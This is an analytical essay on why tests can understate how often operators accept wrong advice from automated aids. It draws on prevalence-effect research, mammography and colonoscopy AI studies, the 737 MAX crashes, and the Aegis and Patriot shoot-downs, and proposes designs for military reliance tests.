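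In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did.

Trained professionals show the effect too. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) found it in new airport security staff, and *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* describes a similar pattern in specialists who examine cervical smears for cancer. The article also reports that false alarms move in the opposite direction to misses, falling when the volunteers' tools were rare. When targets were very common, people missed fewer of them but raised more false alarms.

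The most useful experiment for military testers compared how radiologists read the same mammograms in real work and in a test. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. Spreading these over nine months kept cancers rare, at about 1 per cent of cases instead of the usual 0.3. No radiologist reported recognising an inserted case. Later, six of the radiologists read the same 100 mammograms in a laboratory, where they knew they were in a study and half the cases had cancer.

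The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers in the clinic and 12 per cent in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed, so those seven were visible. A hospital relying on the laboratory result would have expected fewer than half the misses that occurred in the clinic.

Rarity may not explain the whole difference. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the clinic and the laboratory differed in other ways, though they argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients appeared to be real. In the standard statistical model of such decisions, if the radiologists had only become more reluctant to report cancer, their false alarms should have fallen from 27 per cent in the laboratory to about 10 per cent in the clinic. They fell only to 20 per cent. Interruptions or fatigue may have made the task harder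 in the clinic, or the result may be noise, since each observed rate comes from only 50 cases. A tester has much the same reason for caution either way, because an operations room also differs from a test in more than the number of errors.

### How far the effect carries over to machine errors

A July 2026 meta-analysis by Caruso, Fox and colleagues, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before they reported one. This shift was very large, averaging 1.8 standard deviations, but smaller studies tended to find bigger shifts, so the true average may be lower. People's ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change, and professionals did not differ significantly from novices.

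If analysts treat machine errors like other rare targets, a test with many errors will bias both rates. Analysts will be quicker to suspect a label in the test, so they will reject more of the wrong labels and more of the right ones than they would in war, where errors are rarer. Suppose they accept 12 per cent of wrong labels in the test and 30 per cent in war, the same rates at which the radiologists missed cancers. At *e* = 5 per cent, 500 of 10,000 labels would be wrong, and analysts would accept 150 of them, not the 60 a commander would expect from the test.

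That is an inference, because most of these experiments asked people to find objects, not mistakes by an automated aid. An aid's label could make errors even easier to miss, because it leads the analyst to expect a particular object. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, Kunar (2022) studied people searching for rare cancers with a computer aid that highlighted suspicious areas. People performed better when the highlights were correct and worse when they were wrong. They missed fewer cancers, with no more false alarms, when they searched the image themselves before seeing the highlights. Testers who ask analysts to judge each vehicle before showing them the label may therefore find a lower *a* than they would in normal use.

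High stakes may not cancel the effect either. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people became better at finding rare targets when the reward for them was larger, but that rarity affected performance more than reward did. This is only weak evidence, because points in an experiment are a poor substitute for the fear of shooting down an airliner.

Caruso and colleagues also found that the effect was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. They conclude that such experiments may exaggerate the effect for workplaces where people get little feedback. An analyst in war seldom learns promptly what a vehicle really was, so the jump from test to war could be smaller than the laboratory figures suggest. A tester who gives the answer after each label would also measure behaviour under conditions that the analyst will not have later.

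Seeded errors can also change the behaviour that testers are trying to measure. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to find a letter T among Ls. In one block of 250 trials, 10 per cent contained a T. In another, the researchers mixed in 50 extra trials with a T, raising the share to 25 per cent, and told students where the T was after each extra trial. Students found more of the Ts in the original 250 trials when the extra ones were included, without raising more false alarms.

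In another experiment, students looked for both a T and an O. When all the extra trials contained the same letter, students got better at finding that letter but not the other. If a test plants only false launcher labels, analysts might therefore get better at catching those labels and seem more careful than they would be when the aid misses a launcher.

### Some errors are easier to catch

The rate *a* for analysts varies with the type of error. Smoke, shadow or camouflage can mislead the software and make it harder for a person to see that the label is wrong. The overall rate is the average across error types, weighted by how often the aid makes each one.

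Suppose that 80 per cent of the labelling aid's errors involve partly hidden vehicles and 20 per cent involve vehicles in plain view. If analysts accept 24 per cent of the wrong labels on partly hidden vehicles and 4 per cent of those on visible ones, they accept 0.8 × 24 + 0.2 × 4, or 20 per cent, of all wrong labels. A tester who plants these two kinds of error in different proportions will measure a different overall rate for the same analysts.

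| Wrong labels in the test | Hidden vehicles | Visible vehicles | Measured *a* | Implied accepted errors per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The aid's own mixture | 80% | 20% | 20% | 100 |
| Even mixture | 50% | 50% | 14% | 70 |
| Mostly obvious errors | 10% | 90% | 6% | 30 |

Multiplying *e* by *a* therefore works only if the errors in the test resemble those that the aid makes in use.

Larger errors were easier to catch in *EduPanel* (2026), a test in which experts reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts caught 29 per cent of the errors when the rating was two points out, 41 per cent at three points and 55 per cent at four. They caught 51 per cent of false positives and 40 per cent of false negatives. They also objected to 10 per cent of the correct ratings.

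Reviewers sometimes catch different kinds of error at similar rates. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught only between a quarter and a third of the planted errors, whether a message left something out or stated something false. A tester could not have known beforehand that the two rates would be similar.

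People can miss a rare type of error even when errors in general are common. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes an airport-screening game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92 per cent of items whose kind appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those whose kind appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. An analyst who is good at catching mislabelled trucks may therefore still miss an ambulance labelled as a launcher if that error occurs only once in a thousand labels.

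Obvious errors may also hurt trust in the aid more than subtle ones. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) found that people judged an AI more harshly for missing a person who was easy to see. If testers plant obvious errors, analysts may become more suspicious of every later label.

### A workable design

A better test of the labelling aid would use many analysts, long runs and few errors. Suppose the agency recruits 30 analysts and each judges 400 labels over several days. The testers know from earlier tests on stored video where the software errs, so they can give each analyst 20 of its real mistakes, an error rate of 5 per cent.

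This yields 600 wrong labels among 12,000. At one label a minute, each analyst works for just under seven hours. With ρ = 0.1, the 600 errors give as much information as about 207 independent cases. If the analysts accept 20 per cent of the wrong labels, the interval runs from about 15 to 25 per cent, much narrower than 6 to 44.

If an aid errs only 1 per cent of the time, the same run would give each analyst four errors. Testers could plant extra errors to raise the rate to 2 per cent and extend the run to 1,000 labels, which would again give each analyst 20 errors. This would take nearly 17 hours per analyst, but it would change the aid's apparent reliability far less than making half its labels wrong.

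The wrong labels should include vehicles in plain view, partly hidden vehicles and launchers that the aid missed. They should appear in different places and at unpredictable intervals. With 200 errors of each type spread across the 30 analysts, if the analysts accepted 20 per cent of one type, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points either way. The agency should report each type separately, then average the results, weighted by how often the aid makes each type of error. If the enemy later changes its camouflage, the agency can recalculate the average with new weights, at least for the types of error it tested.

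A test should also report results by operator. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* found that some people are predictably better than others at finding rare targets, and an average could hide two analysts who accept almost every machine output. Twenty errors are too few to rank individuals, since an analyst who accepts four may be no worse than one who accepts two, but an analyst who accepts 15 clearly needs attention.

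The agency could also test whether the rate at which it seeds errors changes the result. It could give half the analysts an error rate of 2 per cent and the other half 10 per cent, with the same mix of errors. With 15 analysts in each group and 400 labels each, this comparison would probably detect a difference as large as the radiologists' 18 points, but could easily miss one of five points. The aid's real error rate of 5 per cent lies between the two, so the testers could estimate *a* by interpolation. If they tested only at 50 per cent, they would not know how far acceptance rises as errors become rarer.

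## What changes between a test and live use

Testers who match the aid's real error rate remove one difference between a test and live use. Other differences remain, and they don't all affect operators' behaviour in the same direction.

| What changes after the test | Likely effect on reliance | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Real stakes and fear | More acceptance of advice that points to the safer-seeming action | Weak: reasoning, with no experiment under real danger |
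| Fatigue | Less checking, so more acceptance of wrong advice | Weak: mostly inference |
| Less observation | Probably more acceptance of wrong advice | Weak: other conditions changed too |
| Faster tempo and more recommendations | More acceptance if most advice is right, more rejection if most is wrong | Moderate: arithmetic and civilian data |
| Command pressure and approval rules | Either direction, depending on the rule | Moderate: case studies |
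| Crew experience and turnover | Unclear | Mixed civilian results |
| More time with the aid | More acceptance of wrong advice, at least until a visible failure | Moderate: short civilian experiments |
| Software updates | Operators check for the old errors and miss new ones | Weak: individual cases |
| Use for an untested task | Probably more acceptance of wrong advice | Weak: accident investigations |

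### Fear, fatigue and observation

Testers can't put a crew in real danger, so predictions about fear rest on reasoning. Suppose a missile crew thinks a track is hostile with probability *h*. Let *F* be the cost of firing on a friendly aircraft and *M* the cost of failing to stop a missile. Firing then has the lower expected cost when

*h* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

A crew in a simulator that weighs a missed missile and a friendly-fire mistake equally should fire when *h*, the probability that the target is hostile, is above 50 per cent. If fear of dying makes a missed missile count four times as much, the threshold falls to 20 per cent. The crew will then accept more "hostile" labels, whether right or wrong, and reject more "friendly" ones. So fear makes a crew more likely to fire, and its effect on reliance depends on whether the aid recommends firing.

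Fatigue probably makes operators check less, because checking takes more effort than pressing "accept". Testers can reproduce fatigue more easily than fear, for instance by running a trial at the end of a night shift.

Operators probably also check more carefully when they know someone is studying them. The radiologists in Evans and colleagues' study did better in the laboratory, but cancers were also far more common there, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of observation. Observation could also have the opposite effect, since an analyst who expects a superior to ask why she overruled the software may accept more wrong advice when someone is watching.

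### Tempo and approval rules

The number of recommendations limits the share of them that an operator can check. If a shift leaves time *T* for checking, each check takes time *c* and the software produces *n* recommendations, the operator can check at most a share *T* / (*nc*) of them.

An analyst who has six hours for checking and spends 90 seconds on each recommendation can check 240. She can check them all if the software produces 200 in a shift, but only a quarter if it produces 960. If she picks which to check at random, catches every error she checks and accepts the rest, her wrong-advice acceptance rate rises from zero to 75 per cent with no change in her skill or attitude. She could do better by checking the doubtful cases first, if she can tell which those are. How people behave near this limit is less clear, since the 30-second deadline in the Wharton chatbot experiment did not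 make participants accept more wrong answers.

Approval rules can change reliance more directly. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 fighters taking off from aircraft carriers. The US Navy's manual requires near-total reliance on automation during the catapult launch, telling the pilot to "attempt to remain out of the loop", because manual corrections make a crash more likely. Kahn and colleagues (2024) compare how the Army ran Patriot with how the Navy ran Aegis, and conclude that organisations can use the same technology in very different ways, depending on doctrine and training.

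A commander could change analysts' acceptance rates overnight by asking for 100 approved targets a day instead of 20, or by requiring a written reason for every rejection. Either change would make rejecting advice harder for an analyst than accepting it, so she would probably accept more advice, both right and wrong. Requiring a written reason for every acceptance should have the opposite effect. A test under one of the written-reason rules is a poor forecast of behaviour under the other.

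### New crews, new software and new tasks

The crew using the system in live operations may differ from the one that was tested. If people spend two years in a post and arrive at a steady rate, about half the tested crew will have left a year after the test. Their replacements may be better or worse at catching errors, since experience seemed to help radiologists but not pilots. The replacements may also hear from colleagues that "the software is always right" before they have seen any of its output.

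Even someone who knows an aid well can become less attentive as they use it. Jon McNeill, then president of the carmaker Tesla, tested its Autopilot driver-assistance system himself in 2016. Kahn and colleagues report that he wrote in an email that he got so comfortable he drove past his exits while absorbed in emails and calls. This is only an anecdote, but it fits the decline in checking that Parasuraman and colleagues measured in a flight simulator.

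Operators learn where an aid tends to fail, and an update can make that knowledge wrong. Suppose an analyst knows that the labelling aid confuses buses with missile launchers, so she always checks buses. If an update fixes that fault but makes the software confuse water tankers with launchers, she will check the wrong vehicles. Updates also often arrive without training. In December 2023, Tesla remotely updated the software in two million cars, adding alerts and controls meant to keep drivers attentive while using Autopilot. Drivers received a written summary that they could ignore. Four months later, the American road safety regulator opened a new investigation into Autopilot and the update.

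Operators may also use an aid for a task that nobody tested. Investigators of the first fatal American crash involving Autopilot found that the driver had relied on the driving aid to drive for him, watching a film and ignoring several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. A military unit might take software that was tested on identifying missile launchers and use it to judge whether a vehicle is carrying a commander. The earlier test would not predict the software's error rate on the new task or the share of errors that analysts accept, but the unit might be just as confident in the software as before.

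### Mammography software in the laboratory and the clinic

Computer-aided detection software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, and a radiologist decides whether each mark needs follow-up. American regulators approved it in 1998. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) reports that early studies in its favour took place in laboratories and measured how well the software marked cancers on selected mammograms. Such studies did not measure what radiologists would do with the marks.

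Other laboratory studies also tested the radiologists. In one from 2003, *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists judged 120 cases with and without the software. In 31 of the cases, cancer was found between a clear screening and the next one. The study came after the software's approval, so it can't have been the basis for that decision, but it shows what radiologists did with such hard, selected cases.

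Two large studies later covered real clinics. Fenton and colleagues (2007) used records from 43 facilities in three American states, seven of which adopted the software between 1998 and 2002. Lehman and colleagues analysed 625,625 digital mammograms that 271 radiologists read between 2003 and 2009. In the table, a radiologist "flags" a case by asking for further examination.

| Comparison | Cancers flagged, without → with software | Cancer-free cases flagged, without → with software |
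|---|---|---|
| 2003 laboratory study | 32.2% → 42.1% | 16.9% → 23.9% |
| Fenton and colleagues | No statistically significant change | 9.8% → 12.8% |
| Lehman and colleagues, all radiologists | 87.3% → 85.3% | 8.6% → 8.4% |
| Lehman and colleagues, 107 who read both ways | 89.6% → 83.3% | 10.4% → 9.3% |

The Fenton results come from summaries by NEJM Clinician and by Health Imaging, in *Study questions value of CAD for mammography*. The biopsy rate also rose by 19.7 per cent, according to Contemporary OB/GYN.

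The laboratory result only partly predicted what happened in the clinics. Fenton and colleagues found the extra false alarms there, but no reliable increase in the number of cancers that radiologists caught. In the later data from Lehman and colleagues, the extra false alarms had disappeared too. Their results did not change when they left out each radiologist's first year with the software, which counts against the explanation that radiologists had learned to ignore its marks. The switch from film to digital images may also have played a part.

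The selection of cases could explain much of the gap between laboratory and clinic. In the 2003 study, the software made about 18 false marks for each correct one. In a clinic, where only four or five women in 1,000 have a cancer that screening can find, it made hundreds of false marks for each cancer. Radiologists there had to dismiss nearly every mark, so they could easily dismiss a correct one too.

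The results for the 107 radiologists who worked both with and without the software are more worrying. They missed about 17 cancers in 100 with it and 10 without it. This could reflect omission errors, since Taplin and colleagues found in an earlier laboratory study that radiologists were less likely to flag some visible abnormalities if the software hadn't marked them. But Lehman and colleagues urge caution about this subgroup. Radiologists may have used the software on harder cases, and the confidence interval for the difference only just excludes no effect.

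Clinical studies disagree about the software's effect. A 2008 study by Gromet found that it helped a single reader catch more cancers with only a small increase in recalls for further examination, as reported in AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*. Laboratory tests sometimes match clinical results. A later laboratory test with digital mammograms found that the software had no effect on radiologists' readings, much as Lehman and colleagues found in clinics.

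These rates come from an older generation of software, so they should not be used as forecasts for current medical AI, let alone for weapons. Radiologists also face no enemy trying to fool the software, and cancer registries eventually reveal most of their mistakes. The effect of testing on selected cases probably carries over to military use. If a test contains far more real threats than live operations do, an alert is more often right in the test than in live use, and operators learn to treat alerts differently.

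### The pilots Boeing expected

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. On both flights, a false sensor reading led flight software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), compared the pilots' responses with those Boeing had assumed in its safety assessment of the aircraft.

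The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that Boeing expected pilots to recognise the unwanted movement readily and counter it immediately with the normal controls. If it continued, Boeing expected them to follow a memorised procedure that included cutting power to the motor that moves the stabiliser on the tail. These assumptions were consistent with official guidance.

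Boeing also had pilots assess the hazard in a simulator. The testers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would have, but they did not simulate the false sensor reading that could trigger MCAS. The pilots in the simulator therefore had only the stabiliser movement to deal with. On the real flights, the false reading also made the captain's control column shake and set off warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

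Three crews faced this combination, and each responded differently. On the flight before the first crash, the captain cut power to the motor, restored it, saw the problem return and cut it again. That crew continued with manual controls and landed. The next crew on the same aircraft countered more than 20 nose-down movements with switches on their control wheels, but did not fully counter the last few. The crew in the second crash cut the power, but the aircraft was still badly out of balance. Flight data suggest they restored the power about half a minute before impact, and MCAS then pushed the nose down again.

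Three flights are too few to estimate how often pilots would fail, but they are enough to refute the assumption that trained crews will respond immediately and correctly. The NTSB cites research showing that competing alerts can overwhelm people and narrow their attention, so that they respond late or deal with the wrong problem first. If an air-defence weapon in automatic mode selected the wrong target, such a delay would let it fire.

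Boeing assessed the hazard again after it revised MCAS in March 2016. Pilots flew the revised version in a motion simulator, and Boeing left the hazard rating unchanged. Repeating a test after an update is good practice, but it won't help if the test still omits the conditions that confuse people.

The case doesn't show how often operators accept wrong advice, because MCAS acted without asking the pilots for approval. It is closest to an air-defence weapon in automatic mode and is less relevant to an analyst reviewing a target list. It suggests that testers should introduce a fault at its source. To learn how a crew handles a false track caused by jamming, they should jam the radar or simulate its full effects, including the other alarms, instead of changing one label on the screen. HeraldNet also reported a suggestion that such tests use regular airline pilots as well as highly experienced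 test pilots. By the same reasoning, tests of air-defence systems should include ordinary crews.

### Colonoscopy after routine AI use

An aid can also change how people perform when it is switched off. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres who look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that highlights possible growths on the screen, and from then on the date determined whether the software was on.

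| Colonoscopies | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 28.4% (226 of 795) |
| After it arrived, AI off | 22.4% (145 of 648) |
| After it arrived, AI on | 25.3% (186 of 734) |

The drop of six percentage points in unassisted examinations has a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5 points. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. They suggest that regular use of the aid may leave doctors less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it.

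That explanation is plausible but far from proven. The number of colonoscopies every three months rose from 795 to 1,382 because Poland had suspended a screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), pointed to this sharp rise in workload as a possible cause of the drop in detection. The centres with the highest detection rates before they began using AI also saw the largest drops, which can happen by chance when an unusually good period ends. The average number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy barely changed, so the doctors may mainly have missed less serious growths.

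The study also raises a problem for tests that compare people with and without an aid. After the AI was introduced, the doctors' detection rate was 22.4 per cent without it and 25.3 per cent with it, an apparent gain of 2.9 points. But the assisted rate was still about three points below the 28.4 per cent they had achieved before the AI was introduced, although that difference was not statistically significant. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of AI because doctors in the comparison groups had already become used to it.

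An armed force would have a similar concern if jamming or a cyberattack disabled an aid that a crew had used for months. A test before fielding would measure the manual skills of people who still practise them every day. The study doesn't show that such a crew would accept more wrong advice, because it counted only what doctors found, not how they responded to the software's mistakes. But an analyst needs much the same skill to recognise a launcher unaided as to notice that the software has mislabelled one, so both abilities could decline if that skill fades. The Polish results make this worth testing in soldiers, though they don't indicate how large the effect would be.

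### Can a test certify reliance?

Ingvild Bode, a political scientist, and the international lawyers Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo argue that reliance on AI is a property of the whole targeting process, so no test of one operator at one screen can certify it. Before an analyst sees a label, other people have chosen the data and decided which kinds of target the software should look for. After she accepts the label, a commander and a lawyer may treat her decision as confirmation that it is correct.

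If the analyst accepts a share *a*₁ of the wrong labels, and the commander approves a share *a*₂ of those, the share of all wrong labels that gets through both is *a*₁ × *a*₂. When each rate is 20 per cent, 4 per cent get through. If the commander instead approves 90 per cent because she assumes that the analyst has checked everything, 18 per cent get through. A test of the analyst alone would give 20 per cent in either case. The analyst might also check less because she expects the commander to catch her mistakes, which would raise *a*₁.

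Testers can reply that a realistic test can include the commander, the lawyer and the approval rules. Kahn takes a similar position. She warns that putting a human in front of a machine creates a false sense of security, but argues that armed forces can exercise unusual control over how their people use AI, through testing, doctrine and training.

An army can test the whole process, but a precise result would take many command teams. In the design proposed earlier, 30 analysts judged 600 wrong labels between them. If they accept 20 per cent, 120 wrong labels reach the commanders. Suppose three command teams review 40 each and approve 80 per cent. If decisions within a team have a correlation of 0.1, the figure used earlier for decisions by the same operator, the 120 decisions give about as much information as 24 independent cases. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the commanders' approval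 rate would run from roughly 61 to 91 per cent. Adding command teams would narrow it, but an army has far fewer command teams than analysts.

The 737 MAX case largely supports the argument for pre-deployment testing. Boeing's simulator tests left out alerts that a sensor fault would foreseeably trigger, and engineers could have simulated them. The NTSB responded by recommending better methods for validating assumptions about pilots, which suggests it thought such testing could work.

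The mammography and colonoscopy cases give more support to Bode, Dorsey and Bo. In 2001, American radiologists used detection software for fewer than 5 per cent of screening mammograms. In 2002 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, began paying more for its use, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74 per cent of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. No test of a radiologist at a screen could have predicted that change. In Poland, the drop in detection came after the AI had become part of the doctors' routine and as their caseload grew. A short trial before the AI's introduction would have missed both changes, although a longer one might have caught the first.

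A test can therefore support a conditional certificate, which is less than commanders might want but more than seems possible under the critics' argument. For the labelling aid, the certificate might apply to one software version, up to 300 labels per analyst per shift, analysts with less than three months' use, and commanders who watch the video themselves. If the army then raised the number of labels to 1,000 or let commanders approve targets from a summary, the certificate would lapse until testers measured the rates again. The army could record and check all those conditions, but it couldn't do the same for fear, which no test had included.

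## The test and combat record of Aegis and Patriot

The public knows an unusual amount about how the US armed forces tested Aegis and Patriot, and official investigators have examined what the crews did when each weapon shot down the wrong aircraft. We can still compare the test and combat records only roughly, because many of the original reports are classified or redacted, and nobody recorded how often other crews caught the same kinds of error.

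### What the Aegis trials tested

Congress's auditors had already examined the Aegis trials when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in July 1988. According to *Machine Failing*, by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, the auditors reported many limitations in the part of the testing done at the contractor's site in Moorestown, New Jersey. The site was on land, the testers couldn't fire missiles there, and the version of Aegis they tested differed from the one the Navy fielded.

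Critics also doubted the realism of trials with live targets. Threats came only from a predictable area, and other aircraft left the area just before a test event, so crews could roughly anticipate the direction, timing and type of the next threat. According to people who knew the classified version of the audit, the trials at sea didn't resemble a realistic, demanding fight.

The auditors published their report three weeks after the shoot-down, but they did their interviews between September 1987 and March 1988, so hindsight can't have shaped what people told them.

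Trials like these can show how quickly a crew detects and engages a target, but they are much less useful for predicting whether the crew will hold fire on an airliner. A crew that expects an attack and treats the next aircraft as hostile will usually be right in these trials, so the habit that proved fatal in 1988 could have scored well.

### What Aegis displayed and what the Vincennes crew believed

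On 3 July the Vincennes was in Iranian waters in the Strait of Hormuz, investigating reports that Iranian speedboats were attacking merchant ships. Its radar operators mistook Iran Air flight 655 for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The captain decided to fire about four minutes after the aircraft appeared on radar. Two missiles destroyed the airliner and killed all 290 people on board.

According to Ding, the official investigation found that Aegis had supplied accurate data. Its altitude readings showed the aircraft climbing, as an airliner would after take-off, but the crew reported that it was descending towards the ship, as an attacking fighter might. The 2026 paper by Kahn and colleagues goes further, saying that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as civilian. An operator who read the altitude correctly would still have had to work out what the climb implied.

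The correct altitude readings never became part of the crew's understanding of what was happening. Over-trust is the wrong diagnosis for this error, because a crew that believed the readings would have had a reason to hold fire. Telling the crew to be more sceptical of Aegis could therefore have made things worse. There is also little sign of algorithm aversion, since the crew doesn't seem to have considered the readings and judged them unreliable.

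The display made that mistake easier to make because it did not indicate whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. If the altitude read 9,000 feet and, a little later, 10,500, an operator who remembered the first number would know that the aircraft was climbing, but one who had been looking elsewhere would see only its current altitude. Operators had to compare readings in their heads, on paper or with a calculator while the ship was fighting.

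Investigators first blamed *scenario fulfilment*, in which people who expect a certain event unconsciously ignore or misread evidence that doesn't fit it. Later analysts put more weight on information overload and the awkward display. These explanations are compatible, because an operator who has to reconstruct a trend from memory can more easily see the trend he expects.

A more specific explanation for the reported descent is that operators mistook the aircraft's range for its altitude. The range was falling because the aircraft was getting closer.

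The other explanation comes from a reconstruction by Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway. Aegis may have automatically given the airliner a new track number, the label crews use for an aircraft, and attached the old number, 4474, to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. When somebody on the Vincennes asked about 4474, the answer described the Navy aircraft. If so, the crew did rely too readily on one part of the system, its numbering, and missed the airliner's correct altitude.

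Testers could have looked for all of these errors by sending a climbing aircraft towards a crew that expected an attack, then asking the operators what the aircraft was doing. They would also have needed a second ship and a second aircraft to look for the numbering problem.

### Patriot's two friendly shoot-downs

In automatic mode, Patriot fires unless an operator stops it. A contractor's engineer told Hawley (2017, *Patriot Wars*) that the logic for this mode came from Safeguard, a system designed to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly and wrong classifications are much more likely. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, official guidance was that crews should not use automatic mode.

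In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to direct each step of an engagement. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but the Army was very pleased with Patriot after the war. It then reduced both the experience level of its crews and their training.

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. Such a missile would have been aimed at the battery, so the rules allowed its operators to fire in self-defence.

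Sources disagree about how long the crew had to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than 10 seconds, while a British inquiry that Ding quotes gives about a minute. They may have started counting at different points. The difference matters for judging the crew, because a minute might have been enough to ask another unit about the track, while 10 seconds left little time to do more than accept or reject the label.

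After losing the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They had batteries put their launchers on standby while the system stayed in automatic mode, so it could select a target but not fire. About a week later, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready". He wanted only to prepare for an engagement, but the batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready.

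The Patriot missile was launched at a false track, and there was no ballistic missile to hit. Hawley explains that near the expected target, the missile switched on its own seeker and found a US Navy F/A-18, whose pilot was killed. Hawley doesn't think the launch crew knew what they had hit. To save the pilot, the operators needed to recognise that the track was false, since they couldn't have identified his aircraft from a track that wasn't his.

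An Army board found that there was enough evidence to stop the engagement after launch, and recommended a reprimand for the tactical director. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and considers the reprimand unwarranted. The director either didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. Either way, a log would record his order as acceptance of wrong advice, although he hadn't yet decided to fire.

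### Why 18 per cent isn't an acceptance rate

Hawley's 2007 review counts 11 Patriot engagements by US units in the war. Nine were successful shots at ballistic missiles and two hit friendly aircraft, a friendly-fire rate of 18 per cent. Ding counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements, or 25 per cent. His count includes a case on 25 March in which a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16 and the pilot destroyed the radar site with a missile, causing no casualties.

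Neither figure shows how often crews accepted wrong advice, because neither counts the wrong classifications that crews rejected. Firing on two friendly aircraft or false tracks would mean that crews accepted 50 per cent of the system's errors if it had presented four as missiles, but 5 per cent if it had presented 40. Pilots feared flying near Patriots because the radars locked on to them so often. This suggests that the system may have made more errors than those that led to shots, but a lock-on doesn't prove that it had classified the aircraft as an enemy.

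Even as a share of engagements, two in 11 is a very uncertain estimate. If the engagements were independent trials, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 2 to 52 per cent.

### What the Army knew before the war

After 2003, an Army official asked Hawley's team how more than 20 years of work on Patriot's operators could have missed the problems the team was now describing. Hawley reviewed the available assessments and test reports, most of which came from MANPRINT, the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the people who use it, which began in the mid-1980s. He found that testers had seen some of the problems but the assessments had never discussed others.

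| Problem | Knowledge before 2003 | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The software could misclassify aircraft | Operational tests had shown it | Incomplete software fixes and no warning in operator training |
| Friend-or-foe identification worked poorly | Training exercises had shown it | No lasting fix |
| Crews might fail to correct wrong classifications | Nobody had tested it | The Army assumed that crews would cope |
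| More automation required more expert crews | The assessments didn't discuss it | Less training and experience after 1991 |

The untested assumption in the third row matters most for predicting operators' behaviour. Testers had found that the machine made a particular kind of error, and the Army counted on operators to compensate. Hawley reports that nobody tested whether they could.

Assessors mostly examined controls, displays and symbols, and gave questionnaires to panels of experts. These methods suited the early Patriot, when crews did more of the work by hand, but they changed little as upgrades turned the crew into supervisors of an automatic system. When tests did reveal problems with operators' performance, officials tended to call them isolated training issues that somebody could fix later, and most were not fixed.

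The Army's evaluations of its crews were also misleading. They checked whether crews could carry out routine drills, so a crew could qualify as ready for combat without showing that it could spot a wrong classification. Army investigators later criticised this emphasis on "rote drills" and concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard. They also found a culture that encouraged crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question.

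Hawley says he warned of this in a paper he wrote in 1992, and that a senior technical specialist on the investigation told him the paper had predicted everything that happened. He deserves some credit, but this is his own account, and the Army Research Laboratory did not publish the paper until 2005. A warning about how people use automation is also easier to match to later events than a forecast of what a particular crew will do.

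### The changes and the next test

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot after the war. Hawley quotes its recommendations to move away from a "fully automated philosophy" towards more human control, and to train crews on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". Like the Army's investigators, the board was addressing the problem of a crew that had learned to trust the software and seldom had to practise questioning it.

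The Army responded with a software package called PDB-6 and a new arrangement in which a larger team at battalion headquarters, rather than two people in a van, would decide when to fire. The team would work in a centre similar in concept to the combat information centre on an Aegis cruiser. More people can share the work and question one another, but the Vincennes had such a centre when it shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

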